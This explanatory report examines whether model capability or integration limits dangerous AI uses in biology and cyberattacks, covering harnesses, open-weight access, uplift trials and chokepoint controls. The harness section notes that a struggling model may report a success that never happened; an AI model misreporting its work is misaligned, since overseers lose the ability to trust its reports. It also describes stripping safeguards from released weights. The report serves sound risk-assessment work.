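# Model bottlenecks and integration bottlenecks in dangerous uses of AI

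## What does it mean to say that integration, not the model, is the bottleneck?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing software or describing a photograph. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known kind. Governments, companies and researchers worry that such models could help someone build a biological weapon, guide an armed drone or break into a computer network. But a model only outputs text, code or some other signal, and someone must connect it to equipment, materials and software before it has any effect in the world. Engineers call this integration.

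Integration is the bottleneck for a group attempting a particular harm if a better model would hardly raise its chance of success, but more people with the skills to connect the model to the rest of the operation would raise it a lot. If the group lacks a material or machine that skill cannot replace, the bottleneck is a component. The claim that integration is the bottleneck can be true for one group and false for another, and it can stop being true as models improve, so it can only be checked if it specifies the group and the date.

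### Three layers in a greenhouse

Suppose a tomato grower wants an AI system to run her greenhouse. She subscribes to a language model that can read a table of temperatures and reply that the roof vents should open. The components are everything the model must act through: thermometers, humidity sensors, vent motors, pumps, water and fertiliser. The integrator is the grower, or a firm she hires, who picks the sensors, wires the pumps to a computer and decides what the software may do at night when nobody is there.

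A fault in any layer can ruin the crop. The model may miscalculate what tomatoes need in a heatwave, a humidity sensor may drift until it shows dry air on a wet day, or the integrator may connect the pump for one bed to the switch for another. A stronger model would calculate the tomatoes' needs better and might detect a faulty sensor from odd readings, but it could not physically replace the sensor.

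Much of the integrator's work goes into the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that connects a model to tools, keeps it on task and lets it recover from errors. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness as having a loop, an interface to tools, some management of the model's input, and controls that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. In the greenhouse, the loop reads the instruments, has the model choose an action, checks the result and repeats. The tool interface turns "open vent two" into a signal to a motor. The harness also selects the few relevant readings from months of records, and a rule in ordinary code shuts off any pump after twenty minutes, whatever the model outputs. Macedo requires such rules because a model that is struggling with a task may report a success that never happened.

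*Harness Engineering* (2026) uses the shorthand that an agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps, equals a model plus a harness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly define system integration as combining a model with other software to make something ready for use. Laboratories and aircraft need a broader definition that includes hardware and the people who fit it together.

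One company can work at more than one layer. The AI developer Anthropic makes both the model Claude and Claude Code, a harness that lets Claude write and run software. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal institute LawAI, therefore classifies firms in the AI industry by their role in the chain of events leading to a harm, whatever else they do.

### Who can watch the model at work

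The grower can use a model in two main ways. She can send each question over the internet to the developer's computers, or she can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on a machine in the shed. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbot applications and programming interfaces, to weights, data and code that anyone may download. The release of the weights is the step that matters most for supervision.

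While the model stays on the developer's computers, every request goes through the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, the developer can then block an answer before it reaches the user, end a session, send a suspicious exchange to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. The developer can also fix a weakness for all users at once.

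Releasing the weights removes most of these powers. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall released weights, that users can strip out the safeguards by further training, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. There are still good reasons to want open-weight models. The grower keeps her data private, and poorer institutions can adapt a model they could not afford to train. She can also add her own safety checks, though a hostile integrator can leave them out.

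Even a developer that sees every request to its model doesn't see the whole system. It can read an instruction to open a valve without knowing what the valve is attached to. The integrator knows what the system is for, and the supplier knows who bought the pump. If the model is open-weight, the developer doesn't see the requests either, so only the integrator and the suppliers could notice a dangerous use.

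### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. Bengio and colleagues describe an uplift study as comparing people who have a model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet without AI. A model's exam score doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the person who must act on the answers.

Measured uplift, the extra help a model gives, depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), measures help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. One of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model will show more uplift against an earlier baseline.

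Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. An experienced grower, for example, can tell from the weight of a pot whether to water it. Laboratory work is full of such judgements, and the argument that integration is the bottleneck in biology rests largely on them. Some writers now think that models have begun to supply this knowledge. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, cites as evidence that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise lists the replacement of knowledge that once took decades to acquire among the near-term risks.

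A benchmark scores answers, so the 94% figure supports a narrower conclusion, that experts can put more of their know-how into words than people had assumed and that a model can reproduce it. Only laboratory trials with people can show whether beginners can carry out the advice. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among the deeper checks it may run when automated tests leave doubt.

### Where a project is stuck and where a control can bite

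A bottleneck is the step that most limits whether a harmful project succeeds. A chokepoint is a place where a control can stop or slow misuse. The two can differ, since a step that is easy for everyone who attempts it can still be the best place for a control. Suppose the bottleneck in the greenhouse is the grower's skill at spotting plant disease, because the harvest depends mostly on it. Water is cheap and plentiful, and nobody would say it limits her harvest, but the water company could end her season by closing one valve.

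LawAI describes chokepoints as concentrated infrastructure that authorities can control even when they cannot control the users. Its clearest example is the supply of advanced chips, where one firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use. Chokepoints are useful because only a few firms control them and those firms can withhold what they sell. A chip that one person is using is also unavailable to others, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Controlling the chip supply can restrict the training of new models, but it does much less against someone who already has a finished model and a modest computer. LawAI also warns that such controls fail if dangerous abilities come to need less computing power.

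Sometimes the hardest step for an attacker is also one that defenders can control. OpenAI notes that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, while the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified and the physical barriers include access to fissile material. Fissile material is hard to get and legally controlled, so guarding it blocks the project where it is already weakest. For novel biological and chemical weapons capable of catastrophe, Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the primary barrier. Expertise can't be guarded the way material can, but makers of synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. That check is useful whether or not DNA is the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain.

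Even when integration is the bottleneck, governments should not necessarily regulate integrators, because the ones who matter may be out of reach. Controls on models may still be worthwhile, provided that the project needs a model and the developer can refuse. An analyst who wants to go further can write the project as a chain of steps with a probability attached to each.

### How the question arose

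The companies that build the most capable models started with what the models can do. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company wrote its framework to plan before dangerous abilities arrived. Both documents are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help someone do, that obliges the developer to add protections once a model reaches it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Bengio and colleagues count twelve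 companies that published or updated similar frameworks in 2025, and GovAI traces the frameworks' influence in laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI's thresholds illustrate this idea. A model is "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. The next level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that sets these thresholds.

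These thresholds already include a good deal of integration, so what OpenAI calls a property of the model is often a property of the model combined with tools and scaffolding. For example, a model can reach Critical in biology if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and have it complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help. OpenAI judged Astra by what it could do "with the right tools and access". It also tests its models with the best scaffolds it has, and treats each result as a lower bound because a better scaffold may later improve the same model's performance.

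Scholars of weapons programmes asked why states and groups with money and published science so often failed. They stressed skill and organisation, meaning whether experienced people stayed, worked together and passed on what they knew. On this view, failed programmes seldom lacked information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is a standard statement of it.

Anthropic combines the two traditions in its current policy, accepting that scarce skill is the barrier and asking whether a model can supply it. One threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that can already run a laboratory but lacks one of a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses this second threshold if it can take that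 specialist's place. The scholars' case is strongest where skill depends on manual practice and working relationships, and weakest where it consists of judgement that a person could convey in conversation. The Belfer Center leans towards the companies' side, holding that physical bottlenecks such as equipment and trained staff still matter but are weakening.

### Three places to put a control

People who favor controls on models point out that only a few developers make them. A safeguard in a hosted model covers every user at once, and a flaw that testers find before release does not spread into products built on the model. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so the decision to release them may be the last chance to act. But controls on models can also hinder legitimate work, since the knowledge of viruses that could be misused also serves vaccine research. LawAI cites a stronger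 objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety "is not a model property" because harm depends on how people use the output.

A second group would place duties on integrators, who know what a system is for and what it can access. LawAI rates the firms that deploy AI applications among the most promising targets for regulation, partly because agencies that already regulate medicines, vehicles and finance could extend their oversight to these firms. This approach is best suited to preventing accidents and carelessness. In deliberate misuse, the integrator may be the attacker, who will ignore a duty of care, so the rules can help only by binding honest firms whose services the attacker needs.

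Controls on components have the advantage of coming late. LawAI calls marketplaces and similar platforms "the last major chokepoint before harm occurs", and notes that many of them already follow consumer, export or money-laundering rules and keep records that investigators can use. The Belfer Center recommends screening synthetic DNA and RNA orders across the whole private market and requiring licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. It also wants licensed auditors to check the safeguards on models, so the camps overlap in practice. LawAI's main worry is that, among billions of transactions, even a small error rate blocks many innocent buyers. Platforms often cannot tell whether AI had a part in a purchase, though this hardly matters if the order is dangerous. Cyberattacks are a larger difficulty, because many of the components are programs that people can copy at almost no cost, often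 with no supplier who could refuse.

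## How can one tell which step limits a harm?

An analyst can look for the limiting step by breaking a harmful project into a chain of steps, assigning each a probability of success, and estimating how much the project's overall chance of success would rise if one step became easier. The answer depends on how the steps combine. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Steps that must all succeed

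Suppose a project has three steps, A, B and C, and fails if any of them fails. A group manages A half the time. Having done A, it manages B 40% of the time, and having done both, it manages C only 5% of the time. Its chance of finishing is the product:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01

An AI system that made the group perfect at A would raise its chance of success at that step from 0.5 to 1 and double P to 0.02. Making the group perfect at B would multiply P by 2.5, and at C by 20. The same method applies to a longer chain, with P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn. In any chain, help with one step can multiply P by at most 1/p, where p is the group's current chance of success at that step.

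The same proportional improvement at A or C raises P by the same factor. Raising A from 0.5 to 1 doubles P, and so does raising C from 0.05 to 0.1. C is the bottleneck because the group has much more room to improve there, while A can double only once.

A defender can lower P tenfold by cutting A from 0.5 to 0.05 or by cutting C from 0.05 to 0.005. If the control at A is cheaper, the defender should choose it, even though A is the group's easiest step.

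Risk depends on how many attempts people make as well as on how likely each attempt is to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying the number of people who might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts a year give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. AI could therefore raise the risk a good deal by tempting more people to try, even if it made no step easier.

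### When the weakest link decides

A stricter model replaces the multiplication with a minimum, P = min(p1, ..., pn), so the worst step alone sets the result. It suits work in which the steps resemble pipes joined end to end, where the narrowest sets the flow. Here is the same chain under both models, with each number treated as a score for how well the group does the step.

| Change to the project | Steps multiply | Weakest step decides |
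|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A becomes perfect | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B becomes perfect | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| A and B become perfect | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C becomes perfect | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Much of the disagreement about integration is about which column to use. A model that helps only with planning does not help a group that cannot do the manual work if the weakest step determines the outcome, but it always helps somewhat if the steps multiply.

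Economists use "weak link" for both models. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, task qualities are multiplied together, as in the left-hand column.

The two models can also give nearly the same answer. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a mathematical model of deliberate biological attacks, assumes that the chance of success at each step rises with an actor's resources along a steep S-shaped curve, from almost certain failure to almost certain success. An actor might then have chances of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.03 at three steps. The product is 0.029, almost the same as the chance of success at the hardest step alone.

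In the 2020 model, the number of steps also affects who is the likelier culprit. Suppose a weak group succeeds at each step with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.9, and there are a hundred weak groups for every strong one. If the project takes six steps, a strong group is 729 times likelier to finish than a weak one, which outweighs the weak groups' greater numbers. If it takes three steps, a strong group is only 27 times likelier to finish, so a success most likely comes from a weak group. A tool or service that removes steps can therefore shift the danger towards people who previously posed little threat, even if the remaining steps stay as hard as before.

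Weak links offer only limited reassurance. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that they slow the benefits of AI, because large gains in output require automating nearly all the links, but may speed up the risks. Victims depend on chains too, and damage to one link of a financial system can be very costly. The bottleneck argument is weaker when the attacker only has to break something than when the attacker has to build something complicated.

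### Where the simple chain misleads

Analysts may find no single step that AI transforms, even when AI greatly increases the overall risk. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 at each of five steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises by a factor of 1.3 to the fifth power, or about 3.7. (No probability can exceed 1, so each step must start at about 0.77 or lower.) Gains do seem to be spread out in cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven. Changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, success rates and damage all contributed, and none of the four was the main factor. The estimates rest on expert judgement, some of it simulated with language models, and the researchers advise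 against basing decisions on the exact figures.

In the simple chain, the group also gets only one try at each step. If C fails 95% of the time but takes little time or material to repeat, twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success, and C is hardly a bottleneck any more. This holds only if the failures are due to chance, because a group that lacks a necessary skill would fail all twenty times. Retrying is often quick and easy in software, but in a laboratory each failure can use up materials and weeks of work.

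Independence between steps is the assumption that most often fails. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying that over three steps gives 0.125. The true average is 0.365, because the same skilled groups tend to succeed each time. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, which here means 0.5 for the first step, 0.82 for the second and 0.89 for the third. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask their experts for conditional estimates, and they suggest adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. In cyberattacks, success at one step can also directly raise the chance of success at later ones, because an attacker who has found a working method can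 use it again, as Murray and colleagues note.

Listing too many steps also distorts the answer. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk discusses an objection by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used one of jefftk's estimates as a bad example. The objection is that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look impossible by adding stages. Ten steps at 0.7 each, for example, multiply to less than 3%. jefftk accepts that people can misuse the method but defends careful use of it. Careful use includes leaving out optional steps. In the cyber study, the researchers dropped any step whose failure would not make the whole attack fail.

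A human attacker is harder to model than a machine because the attacker can change plans when a step is blocked. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees, which are diagrams of branching possibilities with a probability on each branch, are not enough on their own to model terrorism. A chain of steps is still useful for finding out whether two experts disagree about the probability at step C or about whether the attacker needs C at all.

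### Time and cost

Probabilities don't measure how long a project takes. If planning takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the whole project goes only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times faster, so a ten-month project still takes eight months. Making planning ten times faster gives nearly the same speed-up, 1.22. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

The saved time still has value, since a group that saves two months on planning could spend them practising step C. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply to give the output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the rest and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others, and an analyst who scores the tasks one by one will get the total wrong. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining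 Work* (2026) finds that gains from AI also depend on how the automatable tasks are arranged in the workflow, as well as on how many there are.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for bottlenecks by identifying the stages of an attack where AI could greatly reduce the time, human effort or specialist knowledge needed, or make the attack much easier to repeat against many targets. A bottleneck is a stage where attackers face significant hurdles and defenders have a better chance to stop them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report the working rule that a bottleneck is any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

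The framework has four stages: analysts collect a set of typical attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, design tests of whether a model lowers the cost there, and combine the results into one score. The team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model far behind today's, on 50 challenges, and the model solved 12. Its success rate was 40% in one group of bottleneck skills and about 6% in another. The researchers attribute the higher rate partly to tasks that did not need a long sequence of exactly correct commands. They also use the framework to judge a defence by how much cost it adds for the attacker.

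Cost and probability can identify different bottlenecks. A step that takes 2% of the budget but usually fails is a bottleneck by probability but not by the 10% rule, while a slow and expensive step that always works is a bottleneck only by cost. Murray, Barrett and colleagues prefer probability because time, money and knowledge have no common unit, though they acknowledge that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift. Probability seems the better guide for a patient group with plenty of money, while cost matters more for criminals who choose the most profitable attack.

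### Where a control would hold

Blocking a step stops a project only if the group has no way around it. Suppose a step can be completed by either of two routes, each of which works independently with probability 0.8. A group that can try both succeeds unless both fail, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Completely blocking one route lowers this to 0.80, a reduction of only a sixth. If the group would have committed to one route from the start, blocking that route may change nothing, because the group can commit to the other. Murray, Barrett and colleagues distinguish these two cases for this reason.

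The two-route calculation gives the first test for a chokepoint, which is whether every workable plan passes through the step. A related test is whether the step's inputs have substitutes, because a project may need an input without needing a particular product. The greenhouse needs water, but a grower with a rain tank does not need the water company. Analysts easily miss substitutes when they study only the plan that past attackers used.

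The number of suppliers matters because a buyer refused by careful suppliers can still order from a careless one. If each supplier independently refuses 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer succeeds 10% of the time when there is one supplier and 65% of the time when there are ten to try in turn. Suppliers can narrow that gap by warning each other about customers they have refused.

A supplier must also be able to recognize dangerous use. The water company knows how much water the grower uses but not what she grows, so it could shut off her water only by guessing or by cutting off everyone. When a supplier can't tell legitimate users from harmful ones, its restrictions burden both.

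The last test is how quickly the control will weaken as necessary inputs become replaceable, suppliers multiply, and equipment gets cheap enough to own. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* accounts for this in its proposal for overseeing made-to-order DNA and RNA. Its lowest tier of oversight applies where people obtain the material mainly through suppliers that screen orders, and the next tier applies where access is spreading and only some suppliers screen. A regulator using these tiers would have to keep checking how much of the supply still comes from suppliers that screen.

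### What legitimate users pay

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the conflict between stopping harm and allowing good uses the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They divide the path to harm into stages: an actor acquires capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Earlier controls tend to be blunter, because a developer deciding what a model may answer knows less about the situation than a platform or police force that sees what someone did with the answer. For example, a question about how to break into a network might come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

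Their formula multiplies two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost, so a control is worth having if the product is above 1, before counting the cost of running it. Suppose a service has a million good uses worth $10 each and ten misuses that do $100,000 of harm each. Its Value Ratio is 0.1. A precise control that stops 90% of misuses and blocks 1% of good uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 90, so the product is 9. It prevents $900,000 of harm and loses $100,000 of legitimate value. A blunt control that stops the same misuses but blocks 30% of good uses has a product of 0.3 and does more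 harm than good. If each misuse did $10 million of harm, the blunt control's product would be 30. Severe harms can therefore justify controls that would not be worthwhile against minor ones.

Real filters can be fairly blunt. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so its detection rate was just under three times its false-positive rate. Their short summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, recommends later controls where they work, but supports restricting capabilities when the harm is especially large, when other measures are not enough alone, or when the restriction can be well targeted. Some early controls barely affect good uses because they only make misuse easier to trace, for example by logging outputs so that investigators can later identify who produced them.

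The formula depends on numbers that nobody has for rare catastrophes. There may have been no misuses so far, and guesses at the average harm may span several powers of ten. A developer can measure how many innocent requests its filter blocks, but usually can't measure how many attacks it prevented.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can fill in such a chain using uplift trials, tests that change one layer at a time, forensic reports and histories of past programmes. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the bottleneck for a defined group, because participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI and researchers can watch what people do with it. But a trial can easily miss an effect when successes are rare. If 5% of beginners complete a whole project without AI, a trial with 75 people in each group would be expected to produce about four completions without AI, and seven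 or eight with it if AI doubles the chance. Luck alone often produces a gap that size, so the trial could not reliably show that AI helped. Researchers can instead measure single steps, where success is more common, but they must then make assumptions about how the steps combine.

A researcher who worked on a laboratory trial with 153 beginners describes other limits of such trials in a post for METR, which tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. It tested one threat, untrained people doing basic laboratory work, so it could not show how much AI helps a team of experts. It may also have underestimated how much models help in practice, since participants can be slow to learn how to get good help from a model and other firms may later build better tools around it. The researcher still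 thinks trials are perhaps the best single source of evidence, and wants them run about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model.

Tests that change one layer at a time, either the model or the harness, are faster and suit software best, but they can mislead when the layers depend on each other. Suppose a weak model in a simple harness solves 10% of tasks, a stronger model alone raises this to 20%, a better harness alone also raises it to 20%, and the two together reach 70%. An experimenter who changed only one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Test environments are also simpler than real ones. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that cyber challenges usually offer one machine or a few, while a company's network may have hundreds or thousands.

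Forensic reports of real attacks include what the tests leave out, such as real defenders and motives. But investigators see only the attacks that were detected and the traces they left. Even a detailed log rarely shows whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. Similarly, the 12,000 cases behind Google DeepMind's framework show where attackers tried to use AI, which may differ from where it helped them most.

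Histories of weapons programmes, such as *Barriers to Bioweapons*, follow whole projects over years, which no eight-week trial can do. They are the best evidence that tacit knowledge once limited states and groups. But there are few of them, they often rest on incomplete records, and they cover projects from before anyone could ask an AI model for advice. Even thirty years without a given kind of attack does not show that such an attack is very unlikely, because at 95% confidence the yearly chance could still be almost 10%.

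Because there are so few cases, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combined them with expert judgement and comparisons with other rare events to estimate a chain of six quantities, from the number of people with a given background to the deaths an attack might cause. Even without help from advanced AI, the top of Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of a lone-actor attack that starts an epidemic was 70 times the bottom. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave similar middle values, also with wide ranges. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, since they relied on the same limited evidence.

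Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest using that uncertainty to choose the next study. An analyst varies each estimate across its plausible range and sees which one changes the total most. In the three-step chain, if experts put A between 0.4 and 0.6 but C anywhere between 0.01 and 0.25, a trial of A could change the estimate of P by a factor of 1.5 at most, while a trial of C could change it by a factor of 25.

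## Does AI advice get untrained people through laboratory work?

In mid-2025, AI advice gave beginners modest help with some laboratory steps, but it did not measurably raise the number who completed a whole sequence of them. The evidence comes mainly from one large trial, which could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate and tested models that are now more than a year old. The gains were much larger on biology tasks done at a computer.

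### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the large trial that METR's post described. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 beginners. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

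Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot multiply on its own. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask a person for help. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

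Four people with AI finished all three core tasks, against five without it. The completion rates were:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

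The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance. That difference was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the AI group succeeded compared with 63% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps in a task follow one another, so a few people who start well will put their group ahead at every later step.

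The team also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis it had not planned before the trial. AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped somewhat or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

The trial was less sensitive for its main result than its designers had hoped. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (from 6.6% of people to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

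The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four in one group and five in the other did. The averages therefore understate how far the most able beginners could get, with or without AI.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before it came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median prediction of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters only slightly lowered their median estimate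 of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looked more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide about one time in four. Experts also stepped in whenever someone was stuck, so the results don't show how far participants would have got without that help. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, although its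 own counts add up to two.

The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its score. An earlier version of the model, which took in video and speech, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 did not seem to make that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders at each stage, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for a small trial to determine whether it helps overall.

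### Beginners at a computer

AI made much more difference to biology tasks done on a computer than to work at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave beginners eight sets of biology problems. Some participants had access to several leading models and some had only the internet. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had studied technical subjects and could program, usually did one long task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest.

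The main reported result, that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times as high. The AI users did better than the other beginners on seven of the eight sets, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. On a test of practical virology, for instance, they scored 28%, the experts 22% and the beginners without AI 5%.

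The models alone often did better than beginners using them. On a test of general laboratory methods, the best model alone scored 49%, while beginners using models scored 25%. People often failed to get the right answer out of the model, or overruled it. They were also overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it.

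The exact size of the gain is uncertain because participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some test questions online, and ten people supplied most of the question-and-answer results. These limitations don't seem enough to explain such a large gain across so many kinds of problem. The study left the models' safeguards in place, but almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them.

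### Why the two kinds of result differ

A small part of the gap comes from reporting the results as odds ratios, which are always further from 1 than the matching ratios of success rates. Assuming a baseline success rate of 5%, the range for the computer tasks converts to a success rate about 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline, compared with 0.74 to 2.62 times for a typical laboratory task. These ranges barely overlap, so most of the gap is real.

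A model can produce everything a computer task requires, so a beginner who copies a good answer gets full marks without understanding it. In laboratory work the model's answer is only advice, and the beginner still has to identify the right bottle and keep a sample uncontaminated for days. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical work.

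The measured benefit of AI also depends on what the comparison group can use. In the one problem set where AI gave no advantage, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that the task was based on. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed most of the work that AI would have saved, though a mistake in the task instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. In the laboratory trial, the internet group could use YouTube, where videos show physical technique that is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

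How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Experts write benchmark questions with the right terms and the details that matter, but a beginner with a failing experiment may not know which details those are. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who exchanged more text with the models were not measurably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

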